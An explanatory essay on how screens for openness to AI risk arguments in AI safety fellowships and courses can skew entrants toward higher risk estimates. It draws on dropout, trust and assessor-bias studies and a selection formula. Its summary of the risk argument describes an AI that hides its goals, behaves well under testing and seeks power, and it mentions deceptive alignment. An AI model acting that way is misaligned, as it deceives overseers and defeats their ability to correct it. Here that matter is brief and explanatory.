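# Why screening for openness to AI risk arguments can still select on risk conclusions

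## What openness screens ask and what they are for

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people enter the field through selective programmes, such as part-time courses, bootcamps of about a week, and research fellowships lasting a few months. The organisations that run these programmes, and the employers that hire from them, look for technical or policy skill. Many also want to know what applicants think about the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe. Often they want people who will engage with the arguments for that possibility, whether or not they end up accepting them.

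Two hypothetical applicants have the same test scores and research record, and equally good references. One puts the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparable before 2100 at 1%, the other at 30%. An interviewer asks each, "How seriously do you take catastrophic risk from AI?", hoping to learn whether they are willing to think about the subject. The applicant at 30% answers "very seriously" and gives reasons. The applicant at 1% has read the same papers, thinks several steps in them are weak, and gives an honest answer that sounds lukewarm. An interviewer who marks the answers for seriousness will mark the applicant at 30% higher, although both considered the arguments equally carefully.

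Over several hundred applicants, marks of this kind will result in an admitted group with a higher average estimate of the risk than the applicants as a whole, even if no interviewer intends or notices it. This can happen in two ways. Applicants who are more willing to engage with the arguments may also be more likely to believe their conclusion, so any accurate test of willingness would also favour believers. Or the test may be inaccurate because interviewers mistake belief for willingness.

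The question about seriousness has this flaw. A 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths in a population of about eight billion, so the applicant at 1% could truthfully have said "very seriously" too, while someone else who had thought just as hard and reached the same estimate could truthfully have said "not very". "Seriously" can refer to attention, probability or concern, and the interviewer has to guess which the applicant meant.

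### The arguments and the terms

*AI risk arguments* are arguments that advanced AI could cause human extinction, permanent loss of human control or a comparable catastrophe. In a common version, developers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, but this does not determine what goals the system ends up with. A system that had goals of its own and understood its situation would have reason to behave well during tests, because its developers would correct any misbehaviour they saw. It would also have reason to gain money, access and influence, which are useful for almost any goal. If the system were more capable than its supervisors and they had no reliable way to inspect its goals, they might discover the problem too late to stop it.

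Ryan Kidd, who runs the AI safety research fellowship MATS, sketched this argument in a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Kidd's main worry was that AI systems would acquire hidden goals, either spontaneously or because developers train them to seek power and make money, and that researchers would lack the tools to detect those goals. Kidd also said that then-current models showed few cases, if any, of sustained deception arising on its own in training.

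Other versions of the risk argument start from people who use AI to build weapons, or from competition between companies and states. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that they can find "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unifies the AI safety community. An applicant answering a question about AI risk may therefore have thought hard about one version and never have encountered the one the assessor has in mind.

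A person's *risk estimate* is the probability they give to such a catastrophe. It means little without the outcome and the date, because one person can sensibly give very different estimates for extinction by 2035 and for loss of control at any time in the future. Risk estimates are also awkward to average. The mean of 1% and 30% is 15.5%, which depends almost entirely on the higher number. It often helps, therefore, to convert a probability p to *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), before averaging. On that scale 1% is about −4.6 and 30% is about −0.85. The midpoint is about −2.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 6%.

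A *screen* is any step used to decide who gets in, such as an application question, an interview, a test or a reference check. An *openness screen* is meant to pass people who are willing to consider AI risk arguments, whatever they conclude. *Engagement* means spending time and effort reading, discussing or answering the arguments, and *endorsement* means accepting their conclusion.

The *applicant pool* is everyone who applied, before the organisation screens anyone. *Entrants* are those who pass every screen and join. A *selection effect* is a difference between a group and the population it came from that results from how the group's members got in. *Skew* is the selection effect at issue here, the difference between entrants' risk estimates and those of the applicant pool. If a fellowship's applicants and entrants both have an average risk estimate of 20%, it has no skew, however much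 their estimates differ from the general public's.

A programme's website can skew the applicant pool, because people read it before they decide whether to apply. If the wording puts sceptics off, fewer of them apply, and comparing entrants with applicants will not detect that loss.

### Five things a screen can measure

"Openness to AI risk arguments" can mean at least five things. The table orders them from hearing an argument to acting on it. For each, it gives a question that would test for it and how an applicant who puts the risk at 1% would probably fare.

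| What the applicant shows | A question that would test it | Can the applicant at 1% pass honestly? |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to hear an argument | "Read this case for AI catastrophe. What would you need to know to assess it?" | Yes |
| Ability to restate it | "Set out the case in terms that its supporters would accept." | Yes |
| Judging it plausible | "Is this a realistic concern?" | Depends on what the assessor counts as realistic |
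| Endorsing it | "Do you agree that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe?" | Probably not |
| Motivation to act on it | "Why do you want to work on reducing this risk?" | Yes, if a 1% chance seems to them worth a career |

Only hearing and restating an argument count as openness in the strict sense, because a person can do both whatever their risk estimate. Barnett and his co-authors, for example, write that they want to engage with critics who tell them their work will destroy the world. They do so at length and reject the critics' conclusion. They should pass a screen for openness in the strict sense. They would fail a screen for plausibility or endorsement, and an organisation that called such a screen a test of openness would be misdescribing it.

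Someone who judges an argument plausible has already reached a conclusion about it, though a weak one. This is also where a screen for openness most easily becomes a screen for belief, because "takes the arguments seriously" can mean "will read them carefully" or "thinks they might well be right". Two assessors on the same panel may use the phrase differently without finding out.

Asking applicants to restate an argument is the better test, but it depends on what they already know. They mostly learn about AI risk by reading in their own time, and people who suspect the arguments are right have more reason to do that reading. A designer can reduce this problem by giving every applicant the same text to read.

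Motivation is the most demanding thing to ask for, so it belongs at the far end of the scale, but a motivated person won't necessarily meet every weaker criterion. Motivation depends on a person's values and alternatives as well as on the probability they assign to the risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% may prefer to work on malaria, while someone who puts it at 1% may think the problem deserves thousands more researchers than it has.

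### What programmes have asked for

Published admission criteria seldom require only that applicants hear the arguments and restate them. The closest example was an early call for applications from BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety and pandemic preparedness. *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, which had a deadline of 5 January 2023, offered participants a place to "engage, evaluate and debate these arguments". A sceptic could accept that invitation without reservation. However, the phrase described the course, not the criteria for admission, and BlueDot also promised participants the company of others who were excited to help mitigate the risks.

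BlueDot Impact asks for more in its guidance for prospective applicants, which is undated but was still online in February 2026. BlueDot says there that it designs its courses for people who "recognise the potential risks of emerging technologies" and want to do something about them. People can only recognise a risk they believe exists, so applicants must at least judge the risks plausible, though the word "potential" leaves some room for the applicant at 1%. Applicants must also be motivated to act, and BlueDot's examples include being willing to change careers or start an organisation. In June 2026 BlueDot was directing newcomers to a free 90-minute course and describing its in-person programmes as being for people who had already decided to work on AI safety.

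In its call for summer 2023, ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, England, gave motivation the same standing as ability. It told candidates that it would assess them on their ability to contribute to research on existential risk and on their "motivation to reduce existential risks". An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. ERA tested that motivation with essay questions, which made up the main part of the application. Of all the published wordings, this one is the furthest from openness, because ERA named the outcome and said it would judge candidates on their wish to prevent it.

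The current wording is softer. ERA's *About the Fellowship*, for the round that begins in January 2027, calls the programme "talent-first" and asks for people from many subjects who are "committed to our mission". ERA now also invites people whose perspectives could improve how the field understands the risks, which a well-informed sceptic might reasonably take as a welcome. But asking for commitment to the mission still demands a particular motivation, and ERA addressed its call for the same round to people working to understand and mitigate catastrophic risks from frontier (the most advanced) AI systems. An applicant who wants to find out whether those risks are large would have to judge whether "understand" covers that work.

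MATS makes clear that it wants more than openness. Its website's advice to applicants in November 2026 says that it looks for people "genuinely committed to alignment, security, and responsible governance", as opposed to people who want a general career in AI. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) Applicants "should already be familiar with AI risk models", which is a knowledge requirement and so belongs with restating. In a January 2026 call, MATS (2026) likewise described an ideal applicant as strongly motivated to pursue a career in AI safety research and as understanding the field as well as someone who had taken a BlueDot course. MATS encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet every criterion.

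MATS defines "mission alignment" for its largest research track in a way that a sceptic could nearly satisfy. Fellows should be able to say why a line of work reduces the risk from frontier models, not just whether it will yield a publication. An applicant who puts the risk at 1% can answer that if models ever learn to deceive their supervisors, this method would catch some of them, but whether that conditional answer counts depends on the assessor.

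Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, used the loosest phrase in its 2024 call for the Anthropic Fellows Program. It welcomed newcomers as much as people who already knew the field, provided they were technically outstanding and showed "genuine commitment to / interest in developing safe and beneficial AI systems". The slash joins two different standards, since interest can mean only willingness to hear an argument, while commitment means motivation. The stated goal is also undemanding, because almost anyone would like AI systems to be safe and beneficial, including people who think extinction very unlikely.

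Anthropic's call also listed signs that a person might be a good fit, starting with being "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". The selection criteria that followed covered technical excellence and research potential. An applicant could fairly conclude that the stated motivation helps people decide whether to apply and that admission depends on the technical record. Anthropic kept the line about motivation for the cohorts that started in May and July 2026. In its announcement for January 2027, it stressed that it cares much more about the ability to carry out research than about credentials. The engineering school USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) summed up the requirements for its students as strong Python programming and an interest in the company's mission of reducing potentially catastrophic consequences of AI.

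A programme in this field can recruit without such language. Oxford AIGI's *Who Should Apply?* invites people who are "motivated to conduct technical research with direct governance impact" and lists the relevant disciplines. This also requires motivation, but for a kind of work, and it implies nothing about how likely a catastrophe is. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* falls somewhere in between, inviting anyone who is excited by its mission.

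Programmes also build on one another's screens. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps in Europe, looks for people who are motivated to make an impact in AI safety and have already taken a first step, such as completing a BlueDot course (ML4Good, 2026). MATS recommends ML4Good and other training programmes to people who want to strengthen an application. By the time someone applies to MATS, they may have passed two or three earlier screens that each required motivation. A small skew at each stage could add up to a large one, and MATS would see only the last part of it by comparing its entrants with its own applicants.

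Published wording is a rough guide to what assessors score. The application for the summer 2026 MATS cohort asked applicants to rank AI risks and scored them from 0 to 100 on how closely their ranking matched a reference ordering. MATS's May 2026 analysis, *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, presents this as one of three ways to capture whether people work on AI safety "for the right reasons". The score is hard to place on the scale because it can test different things in different applicants. Someone who knows the field well can guess the expected order and reproduce it, which shows an ability to restate. But someone equally knowledgeable who disagrees with the field's priorities loses marks for answering honestly, so for that person the question tests endorsement.

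Applicants whose scores were in the top fifth were also about four times as likely as those in the bottom fifth to appear on a research group's ranked list. A companion overview from MATS (2026) calls the score a cheap and effective screen and recommends keeping it. "Effective" here means that the score predicts which applicants the mentors' groups rank. A question could predict this very well and still admit few people who disagree with the reference ordering.

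MATS also values a different kind of openness. In its January 2026 call, it lists traits of fellows who do well, including strong reasoning outside their own field and a willingness to revise or abandon initial ideas. Neither trait involves a view about AI, so an organisation could look for both with a *topic-neutral task*, a reasoning test whose material has nothing to do with AI risk.

### Why organisations screen for more than openness

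Kidd (2023) gives the fullest defence of screening for motivation, in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* and the discussion beneath it. Kidd was responding to the worry that training programmes might increase the number of people working on AI capabilities, that is, on making AI systems more powerful. Kidd replied that MATS would advertise more widely but keep selecting for people motivated by existential risk. Because MATS offered mentorship from scientists at leading AI companies, Kidd expected it to attract ambitious researchers with no particular interest in safety. Admitting them might speed up their contribution to capabilities and take places from people who were motivated by the risk. Kidd also worried about reputation, since in a young field funders and the public could be misled by projects that are called AI safety but only make AI easier to sell.

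Displacement seems to be much the stronger of the two main reasons, judging by Kidd's own numbers. MATS estimated that one additional safety researcher was worth five to ten additional capabilities researchers, because most capabilities work achieves little. On that estimate, a fellow who goes to work on capabilities does harm equal to a tenth to a fifth of one safety researcher's contribution. If the fellow also kept out someone who would have become a safety researcher, that person's whole contribution is lost too. The additional loss is that large only if the person kept out finds no other way into the field. That is doubtful now that several similar fellowships exist, but it is not absurd, because places are scarce in all of them.

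MATS still selects for motivation, but it now justifies this to applicants by its donors' purpose rather than by the harm an uncommitted fellow might do. Its current advice says that it is a philanthropically funded non-profit whose only goal is to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, so it wants people committed to that goal. Kidd's emphasis on capabilities has also changed. In January 2026 Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work", which makes it harder to argue that uncommitted people are the ones who speed up AI. The argument that an uncommitted fellow takes a committed applicant's place has, if anything, grown stronger, since MATS now admits only about 4–7% of applicants.

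MATS faces internal pressure to go further. The May 2026 analysis cites a memo by Chris Ackerman that argues for filtering graduating fellows more aggressively on their commitment to AI safety. But the score that decided who advanced in the largest track combined research, technical and soft skills, with no separate component for motivation. In the January interview, Kidd mostly described a process of coding tests, work samples, references and finished research, with much left to the individual mentor.

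Other reasons for screening concern the work itself. In the same interview, Kidd said that someone who does not know what deceptive alignment is (a system behaving well only because it is under observation) would be a poor fit for a group studying how to control such systems, but that this gap would probably matter less for research on the internal workings of models. This supports testing knowledge only where the job requires it. Elsewhere, Kidd has written that leadership and independent roles "greatly benefit from deep mission alignment". That claim is more convincing for roles in which nobody checks daily decisions than for an engineer who follows a supervisor's plan.

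Anthropic also uses the fellowship to recruit. It reported in January 2026 that over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts had received a full-time offer, so it asks about motivation partly to assess future colleagues. But in its 2024 call, Anthropic also said that safe AI development needs "a diversity of perspectives", which is a reason to screen loosely. BlueDot screens because it exists to get people into full-time work on these problems, and a place on a course does little for that goal if it goes to someone who enjoys the discussions and then returns to their old job.

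None of these reasons requires a high risk estimate. The applicant who puts the risk at 1% and intends to spend ten years on the problem would address Kidd's worry about displacement and satisfy MATS's donors, Anthropic's recruiters and BlueDot. But the organisations have to predict what applicants will do from essays and interviews in which they explain why they care. "Because I think there is a 30% chance that it kills everyone" is easy to write and convincing. The applicant at 1% has to explain why a small probability deserves a career, to an assessor who may never have needed that explanation.

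## Why people who already agree are more likely to engage

Among applicants who have read the papers, those who put the risk at 1% are probably rarer than those who put it at 30%. People who expect an argument to be wrong have less reason to spend time reading it. Doubters also drop out as a discussion goes on, and they are less likely to trust the people making the case. Willingness to engage with the arguments is therefore linked to belief in the risk before anyone applies, and assessors' mistakes add to this.

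### The cost of finding out

Suppose that engaging with an argument takes a person c hours. If the argument is right, engaging brings a benefit worth B hours, because the person can change their career or donations in time to do some good. If it is wrong, they gain nothing. Someone who gives the argument a probability p of being right expects a benefit of pB, so it makes sense for them to engage when pB is greater than c, which means when p is greater than c/B.

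For example, suppose that reading the main arguments properly takes 20 hours and that finding out they are right would be worth 1,000 hours. Reading them is then worthwhile only if p, the chance that they are right, is above 2%. Suppose also that there are four groups of equal size, whose risk estimates before reading are 1%, 5%, 20% and 40%, and treat those estimates as p. (This is a simplification, since an argument for a 10% risk could be entirely right.) The average across the four groups is 16.5%. People at 1% expect only 10 hours' worth of benefit from 20 hours of reading, so they don't engage. The other three groups do, and their average is 21.7%. Averaging in log-odds shows a larger rise, from about 9% to about 17%, because the missing group is far below the others on that scale.

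Nobody in this example is closed-minded or has changed their mind. The result also doesn't require a sharp threshold. If 20% of the lowest group engage, 40% of the next, and 60% and 80% of the two after that, the average among those who engage is 23.1%.

Higher stakes lower the threshold. If B were 10,000 hours instead of 1,000, the threshold would be 0.2%, so all four groups would engage and the skew would disappear. One could argue that since no stakes are higher than human extinction, every reasonable person should engage, including the person at 1%.

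But B is the benefit of one person's engaging, which depends on how much difference that person can make. Economists call it "rational ignorance" when people choose not to become informed because the likely benefit isn't worth the effort. *The role of personality, authoritarianism and cognition*, a study of voters in Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership, uses this idea to explain why many of them knew little about the EU. Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, similarly argues that one person's mistaken belief about climate change has no effect on the danger to anyone, because one person's vote and purchases count for so little. For most people, then, the threshold for AI risk arguments could be quite high despite the stakes. It should be lower for a machine-learning researcher who could move into safety work, so this source of skew may be weaker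 among such researchers than among the public.

People also have good reason not to choose what to read based on stakes alone. Many religions make claims with stakes as high as extinction, and someone who spent 20 hours on every such claim would have little time for anything else. It is sensible to ignore claims that seem very unlikely, but screening for people who engage with AI risk arguments then excludes those with the lowest risk estimates.

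Some doubters engage because they enjoy the debate or can publish a rebuttal. If engaging brings a benefit D even when the argument is wrong, the condition becomes pB + (1−p)D > c. If D is greater than c, even people with a very low p engage. A machine-learning researcher whose colleagues all discuss AI risk at lunch may be in this position.

Anyone who follows the news in 2026 comes across warnings of AI catastrophe without looking for them, whereas fifteen years ago they would probably have had to look. This makes exposure a weaker sign of belief. Suppose that 50% of believers and 10% of doubters had once heard the arguments. Learning that a person had heard them would then have multiplied the odds that they were a believer by five. If the figures are now 98% and 90%, it multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. Asking applicants whether they have heard the arguments would therefore cause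 little skew, but it would also reveal little, because people can hear an argument on the news without showing any willingness to listen, the lowest step on the five-step scale. Asking how much they have read would cause more skew. BlueDot's free introduction has cut the time needed for a first proper look to 90 minutes, but a book or a full course still takes many hours, and doubters still have less reason to spend them.

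### Dropping out between rounds

Most people weigh a case in stages. They hear an opening argument, decide whether the subject deserves more of their time, raise an objection, hear a reply and decide again. The economist Philip Trammell worked out the consequences of this process in his essay *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* Nuño Sempere (2023) recommended the essay in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, which argues against very high risk estimates. Noosphere89 (2025) reposted the essay's central passage on the forum LessWrong under the same title.

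Trammell assumes that how compelling an argument seems to a person equals its true strength plus a random error that averages zero across people. Those who find the first round of arguments compelling enough go on to a second, in which a supporter answers their remaining objections, and the rest drop out. The people who reach later rounds are therefore disproportionately those who overestimated the strength of the earlier arguments.

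Suppose a case has five rounds, each round persuades 70% of the people who hear it, and 1,000 people hear the first round.

| Round | Hear it | Accept it | Drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 490 | 210 |
| 3 | 490 | 343 | 147 |
| 4 | 343 | 240 | 103 |
| 5 | 240 | 168 | 72 |

Of the 240 people who hear all five rounds, 168 accept the conclusion, so 70% of the deeply engaged are believers. If all 1,000 had to hear every round, the same 168 would accept every step, but they would make up only 17% of the group. Dropping out raises the share of believers by removing 760 doubters from the count of people who have engaged with the whole case. The 70% is the acceptance rate for the last round.

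That figure would be the same even if the opening argument were much worse. If it persuaded only 20% of its hearers, while the other four rounds each still persuaded 70%, 200 people would hear the second round, about 69 would hear the fifth and 48 would accept it. Believers would still make up 70% of the deeply engaged, although only 5% of the original 1,000 would accept every step. The number of people who know the whole case and reject it would fall from 72 to about 21.

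In an exchange that Noosphere89 quotes, the LessWrong user 1a3orn concluded that a movement with a bad step early in its case will face fewer objections to the later steps, because the people most likely to object have already left. 1a3orn compared this to advance-fee fraud, in which an implausible opening letter puts off everyone except the people most likely to pay, though a movement can drive away its critics without intending to. An abrasive leader can also do this unintentionally, because critics stop reading and the leader's arguments then appear to have no answer.

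The result is very reassuring to believers, because most of the people they know to have studied the case agree with it. Doubters stop at different steps, so they give different reasons, and most people who considered the same step disagree with them. For example, someone who rejects the third step disagrees with 343 of the 490 people who heard it. Yet doubters make up 83% of the original 1,000. An assessor who believes the arguments and reads fifty sceptical applications may find fifty different objections and know an answer to each. The assessor could easily conclude that sceptics haven't done the reading, which is in a sense true of many, because they stopped when a step failed to convince them.

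The believers may still be right. Noosphere89 points out that in some fields a few exceptionally able people account for much of the progress, so a small group with an extreme view may have followed an argument that most people could not. Outsiders will struggle to tell such a group from one misled by a selection effect.

The 17% also depends on how the rounds are related. If the conclusion depends on every round, so that anyone who rejects one must reject the conclusion, the figure is exact. But if later rounds answer earlier objections, some of the people who left might have been persuaded had they stayed. If the replies would have persuaded half of the 832 doubters, 584 of the original 1,000 people would accept the conclusion, and 17% would be a serious underestimate. Trammell expects that most people chosen at random and made to hear everything would remain unconvinced, but the arithmetic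 alone cannot establish this. Testing it for AI risk requires getting doubters to stay to the end, as some forecasting tournaments have tried to do.

In the discussion beneath the post, a user called Raemon gave a reason for trusting the believers more. Raemon had been wary of AI risk arguments because they were complicated enough to persuade people without being true. Over four years, reading the critics' replies helped change Raemon's mind, because the critics did not seem to understand or address the main points. Weak criticism is evidence for a case, since a sound case should attract fewer good objections than an unsound one. But criticism would also be weak if doubters dropped out early, because they would know only the first round of arguments, and someone who thinks a case is hopeless will seldom spend years writing a thorough rebuttal. Noosphere89 accepted that poor criticism counts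 in an argument's favour but thought the selection effect left it with little weight. That seems right, at least until critics have had as much time and reason to develop their side as supporters have. Raemon added that some more recent critics had dealt with most of the real points, though without showing that the risk was small.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, questioned whether people go through the rounds in order. They may instead look at all the arguments, some reading more than others, and lose patience with the subject as a whole. Steiner did not think this made much difference, and it doesn't much change the share of believers among the deeply engaged. Suppose that 170 people in 1,000 find the case convincing, and that 80% of them but only 8% of the other 830 spend more than 20 hours on it. About 136 believers and 66 doubters then pass the 20-hour mark, so 67% of the deeply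 engaged are believers.

If doubters have sampled every part of the case, including the replies, as in Steiner's version, an assessor can no longer assume that they stopped before the best arguments. But the skew would disappear only if the amount people read did not depend on how convincing they found it, as might happen when a university course sets the reading for everyone.

### Choosing whom to listen to

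People also decide whose arguments are worth hearing, often before they know what the arguments are. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes (2020), in *The Role of Trust in Argumentation*, treats arguing as an exchange. The speaker offers reasons and evidence, and the listener gives time, attention and perhaps useful objections. Because their time is limited, listeners choose people who seem to know the subject and to argue in good faith. Research on other kinds of exchange suggests that when people expect bad faith, they stick with partners they already know, even if they could do better elsewhere.

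In *Can arguments change minds?* (2023), Dutilh Novaes divides the process by which arguments change minds into three stages. A source first has to reach a person and get their attention. The person then decides whether the source deserves a hearing, and only then examines the argument itself. The sources whose arguments a person examines are therefore a subset of those they consider worth hearing, which are a subset of those they come across. If the process fails at any stage, the argument will not change the person's mind, however good it is.

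The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier holds that arguments are useful because listeners who don't trust the speaker can still evaluate the reasons. Dutilh Novaes replies that listeners often cannot evaluate them well. They may lack the specialist knowledge, and they may know that a bad argument can look like a good one. A person who suspects that someone is trying to mislead them can therefore reasonably decline to listen. Dutilh Novaes gives the example of people who refuse to consider the evidence for vaccines because they suspect the motives of drug companies.

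A programmer might suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful, and so never read the arguments about AI risk. Another might read several papers because a close friend who works in AI safety recommended them. The two may be equally open-minded and may have started with the same risk estimate.

Trust can skew who engages only if it correlates with belief, and there is good evidence that people trust those who agree with them. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, asked Americans to sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". Participants also gave their views on political statements, and in both tasks they saw the answers of four other "participants", which were actually computer programs. They then sorted more shapes, choosing each time which of two sources to consult. They expected a bonus for good performance,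 so they had a reason to pick the source that was better at sorting shapes.

| Source | Agreed with the participant on politics | Right about shapes | Share of all choices | Average competence rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded and accurate | 80% | 80% | 33% | 75 |
| Like-minded but guessing | 80% | 50% | 30% | 69 |
| Not like-minded but accurate | 20% | 80% | 24% | 63 |
| Not like-minded and guessing | 20% | 50% | 13% | 56 |

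Participants had seen how often each source was right about shapes, a task that had nothing to do with politics. They still consulted the guesser who shared their politics more often than the accurate source who disagreed with them politically, and they rated the guesser as more competent at the task.

The experiment exaggerates the problem in one respect. Which shapes were blaps was random, so participants could not check a source's answer by thinking about it, whereas people can check at least some steps of an argument. The main analysis also included only the 97 of 154 participants who had correctly worked out which sources shared their politics. But AI risk may be a harder case, because the listener disagrees with the speaker about the same subject on which the listener has to judge the speaker's competence. Marks and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of that kind, in which people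 assessed financial assets and saw other people's judgements. Participants gave others considerable credit for correct judgements they had agreed with, and hardly any for correct judgements they had disagreed with.

Distrust can be overcome. Dutilh Novaes describes two people who left extreme movements after long arguments with outsiders. Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, an American congregation known for picketing funerals, and met other views at school but wasn't moved by them. Phelps-Roper began to take the arguments of the church's critics seriously only after getting to know some of them on Twitter, and left the church in 2012. Derek Black, the child of a prominent white supremacist, went to college with a dozen studies that supported the family's racial theories. Fellow students who invited Black to their Friday-night dinners answered with many more and better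 studies, and after a year or two Black gave up the theories. Both had probably met the counterarguments earlier or could have found them, but now the arguments came from people they respected.

Dutilh Novaes presents these cases only as evidence that arguments can sometimes change minds, and warns that trust can lead people to false beliefs as easily as to true ones. Scott Hill (2024), in *The relevance of belief outsourcing to whether arguments can change minds*, doubts even that modest claim. The cases fit equally well with what Hill calls belief outsourcing, in which people hear the arguments but adopt the beliefs of those they trust because of that trust. The disagreement affects how an assessor should interpret a long record of engagement. An applicant who has spent a year among AI safety researchers may have adopted their risk estimates out of trust, as Hill's account suggests, or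 the arguments may have had more influence, as Dutilh Novaes's does. Either way, people who distrust the field will seldom have such a record.

### Mistaking agreement for openness

A doubter who has stayed with the arguments this long still has to convince an assessor that they are open to them, and disagreeing seems to make that harder, even for someone who has listened well. *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening* (Ren and Schaumberg, 2024) reports 11 studies with 3,396 adults, in which speakers rated how well another person had listened to them. Ren and Schaumberg controlled the listener's behaviour during the conversation and then, once it was over, varied whether the listener agreed. Speakers consistently rated listeners who disagreed as worse listeners, and differences in the listeners' likeability did not explain the effect. Speakers apparently assumed that their own view was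 correct and that anyone who had listened properly would have accepted it.

An assessor who finds AI risk arguments convincing can easily reason in the same way about an applicant who doesn't. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that speakers in one of the studies did give good ratings to listeners who disagreed but showed respect and interest and explained their disagreement in general terms. However, the speakers took this to mean that the listeners partly agreed with them. A tactful applicant who puts the risk at 1% might therefore pass an interview because the assessor thinks their estimate is higher than it is.

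People also judge a test of open-mindedness by who does well on it. In Kahan's experiment, 1,750 American adults answered the same three short reasoning problems, then rated on a six-point scale how far they agreed that the problems were good evidence of how reflective and open-minded someone is. When they knew only that psychologists used the test for this purpose, left-leaning and right-leaning participants both gave an average rating of 3.0. When Kahan told them that people who accept climate change had scored better, the average was 3.5 on the left and 2.4 on the right. When he told them that climate sceptics had scored better, it was 2.6 on the left and 3.1 on the right.

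Being good at reasoning did not protect people from this. Among those told that climate sceptics had scored better, the gap between the two sides in their probability of calling the test valid was 28 percentage points wider for people who had scored high on it themselves than for low scorers. Among those told that believers in climate change had scored better, the gap was about the same for high and low scorers. An organisation whose staff mostly accept AI risk arguments should therefore be wary of its own sense that a screen works, because staff may find a screen more convincing if it tends to pass people who agree with them.

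People also tend to rate evidence more highly when it supports what they already believe. In *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a study of opinions about violent video games, people who believed that the games do harm rated the quality of a study that found an effect at 4.71 on average, and one that found none at 3.21. Sceptics preferred the study that found no effect, by 4.15 to 3.36. Assessors of essays on AI risk have a similar task, since they must judge the quality of reasoning whose conclusion they may like or dislike.

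Choosing open-minded assessors would probably not solve the problem. Psychologists use questionnaires to measure actively open-minded thinking, which is roughly the habit of looking for reasons against one's own view and taking them seriously. People who score highly are less prone to most of the reasoning errors that psychologists study. But *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, a review of these questionnaires, reports that the scores have little or no relationship with how strongly people favour their own side when they produce or judge arguments.

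None of these experiments involved an admissions panel or AI risk. Several used American party politics, which provokes strong feelings. Assessors who mark against a written key may also do better than people rating someone who has just disagreed with them. Still, Ren and Schaumberg found the effect across many topics, and an unstructured question about how seriously an applicant takes AI risk would do little to prevent it.

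Quick rejections are especially easy to misread. A person has to be satisfied with every step of a five-step argument to accept it, but needs only one bad step to reject it, so a good sceptical answer may be short: "This assumes that training will give the system long-term goals, and I haven't seen evidence that it does." An applicant who has had the same discussion twenty times may give that answer within seconds. An assessor who rewards length, or coverage of the whole argument, will mark it below a believer's explanation of all five steps. A short answer can also come from someone who has never thought about the matter. The assessor can find out by asking what evidence would change the applicant's mind, but it is only fair to ask believers the same question, since a quick "yes, I find it very worrying" may reflect just as little thought.

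These mistakes can skew who gets in even when believers and doubters are equally open-minded. Suppose the pool has 50 doubters who put the risk at 5% and 50 believers who put it at 30%, and 60% of each group are open-minded. The assessor passes 90% of the open-minded believers but only 60% of the open-minded doubters, and wrongly passes 40% of the closed-minded believers and 10% of the closed-minded doubters. Of the 55 people who pass, 35 are believers and 20 are doubters, and their average estimate is about 21%, compared with 17.5% in the pool. The assessor has passed eight closed-minded believers and turned away twelve open-minded doubters.

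## How to estimate the size of the skew

In the example of fifty doubters and fifty believers, the skew was about 3.5 percentage points, but calculating it required the number of people of each kind the assessor would pass, which a designer seldom knows. A designer can instead use a standard result from the theory of selection to estimate the skew from how closely the marks follow applicants' risk estimates, what share of applicants get in, and how much those risk estimates vary.

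### The formula

When people are chosen for their score on one trait, the average of a second trait moves by

r × i × σ

Here r is the correlation between the two traits in the pool, i is the selection intensity, and σ is the standard deviation of the second trait. In an openness screen, the first trait is the score assessors give and the second is the applicant's risk estimate in log-odds.

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1. If it is 0, marks have no linear relationship with risk estimates and the formula gives no skew. The standard deviation σ measures spread. In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. The selection intensity i is the gap between the entrants' average mark and the pool's, measured in standard deviations of the marks.

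Suppose a programme admits the 10% of applicants with the highest marks, and marks are normally distributed. Entrants' marks then average 1.755 standard deviations above the pool's mean. Across the whole pool, applicants whose marks are one standard deviation above the mean have risk estimates that average r standard deviations above the mean. Entrants' risk estimates therefore average 1.755 × r standard deviations above the pool's mean. Multiplying by σ converts this to log-odds.

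If marks are normally distributed, i depends only on the share admitted. *Univariate and Multivariate Selection* (Walsh, 2016) shows that i equals the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff, divided by that share.

| Share admitted | Selection intensity i |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 25% | 1.27 |
| 10% | 1.76 |
| 5% | 2.06 |
| 1% | 2.67 |

A screen that passes nine in ten applicants therefore cannot cause much skew, even if its scores closely track applicants' beliefs. Among very selective programmes, differences in the admission rate matter less than one might expect. Cutting the rate from 10% to 5% raises i by only about a sixth.

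Plant and animal breeders use this theory to predict the effects of choosing which individuals reproduce. According to the textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, elements of it appear in Karl Pearson's work from 1903, and Jay Lush popularised it in 1937. Breeders have long had to allow for changes in traits they did not select. Walsh describes an experiment in which researchers bred fruit flies for 25 generations, some for more bristles on the abdomen and some for fewer. By the end, the flies bred for more averaged 26.4 bristles on another part of the body and those bred for fewer averaged 12.8, although the researchers had not selected for those bristles. Breeders must also work out how much of a change passes to the next generation, but a screen designer needs only the change among the individuals selected, which Walsh calls a correlated selection differential.

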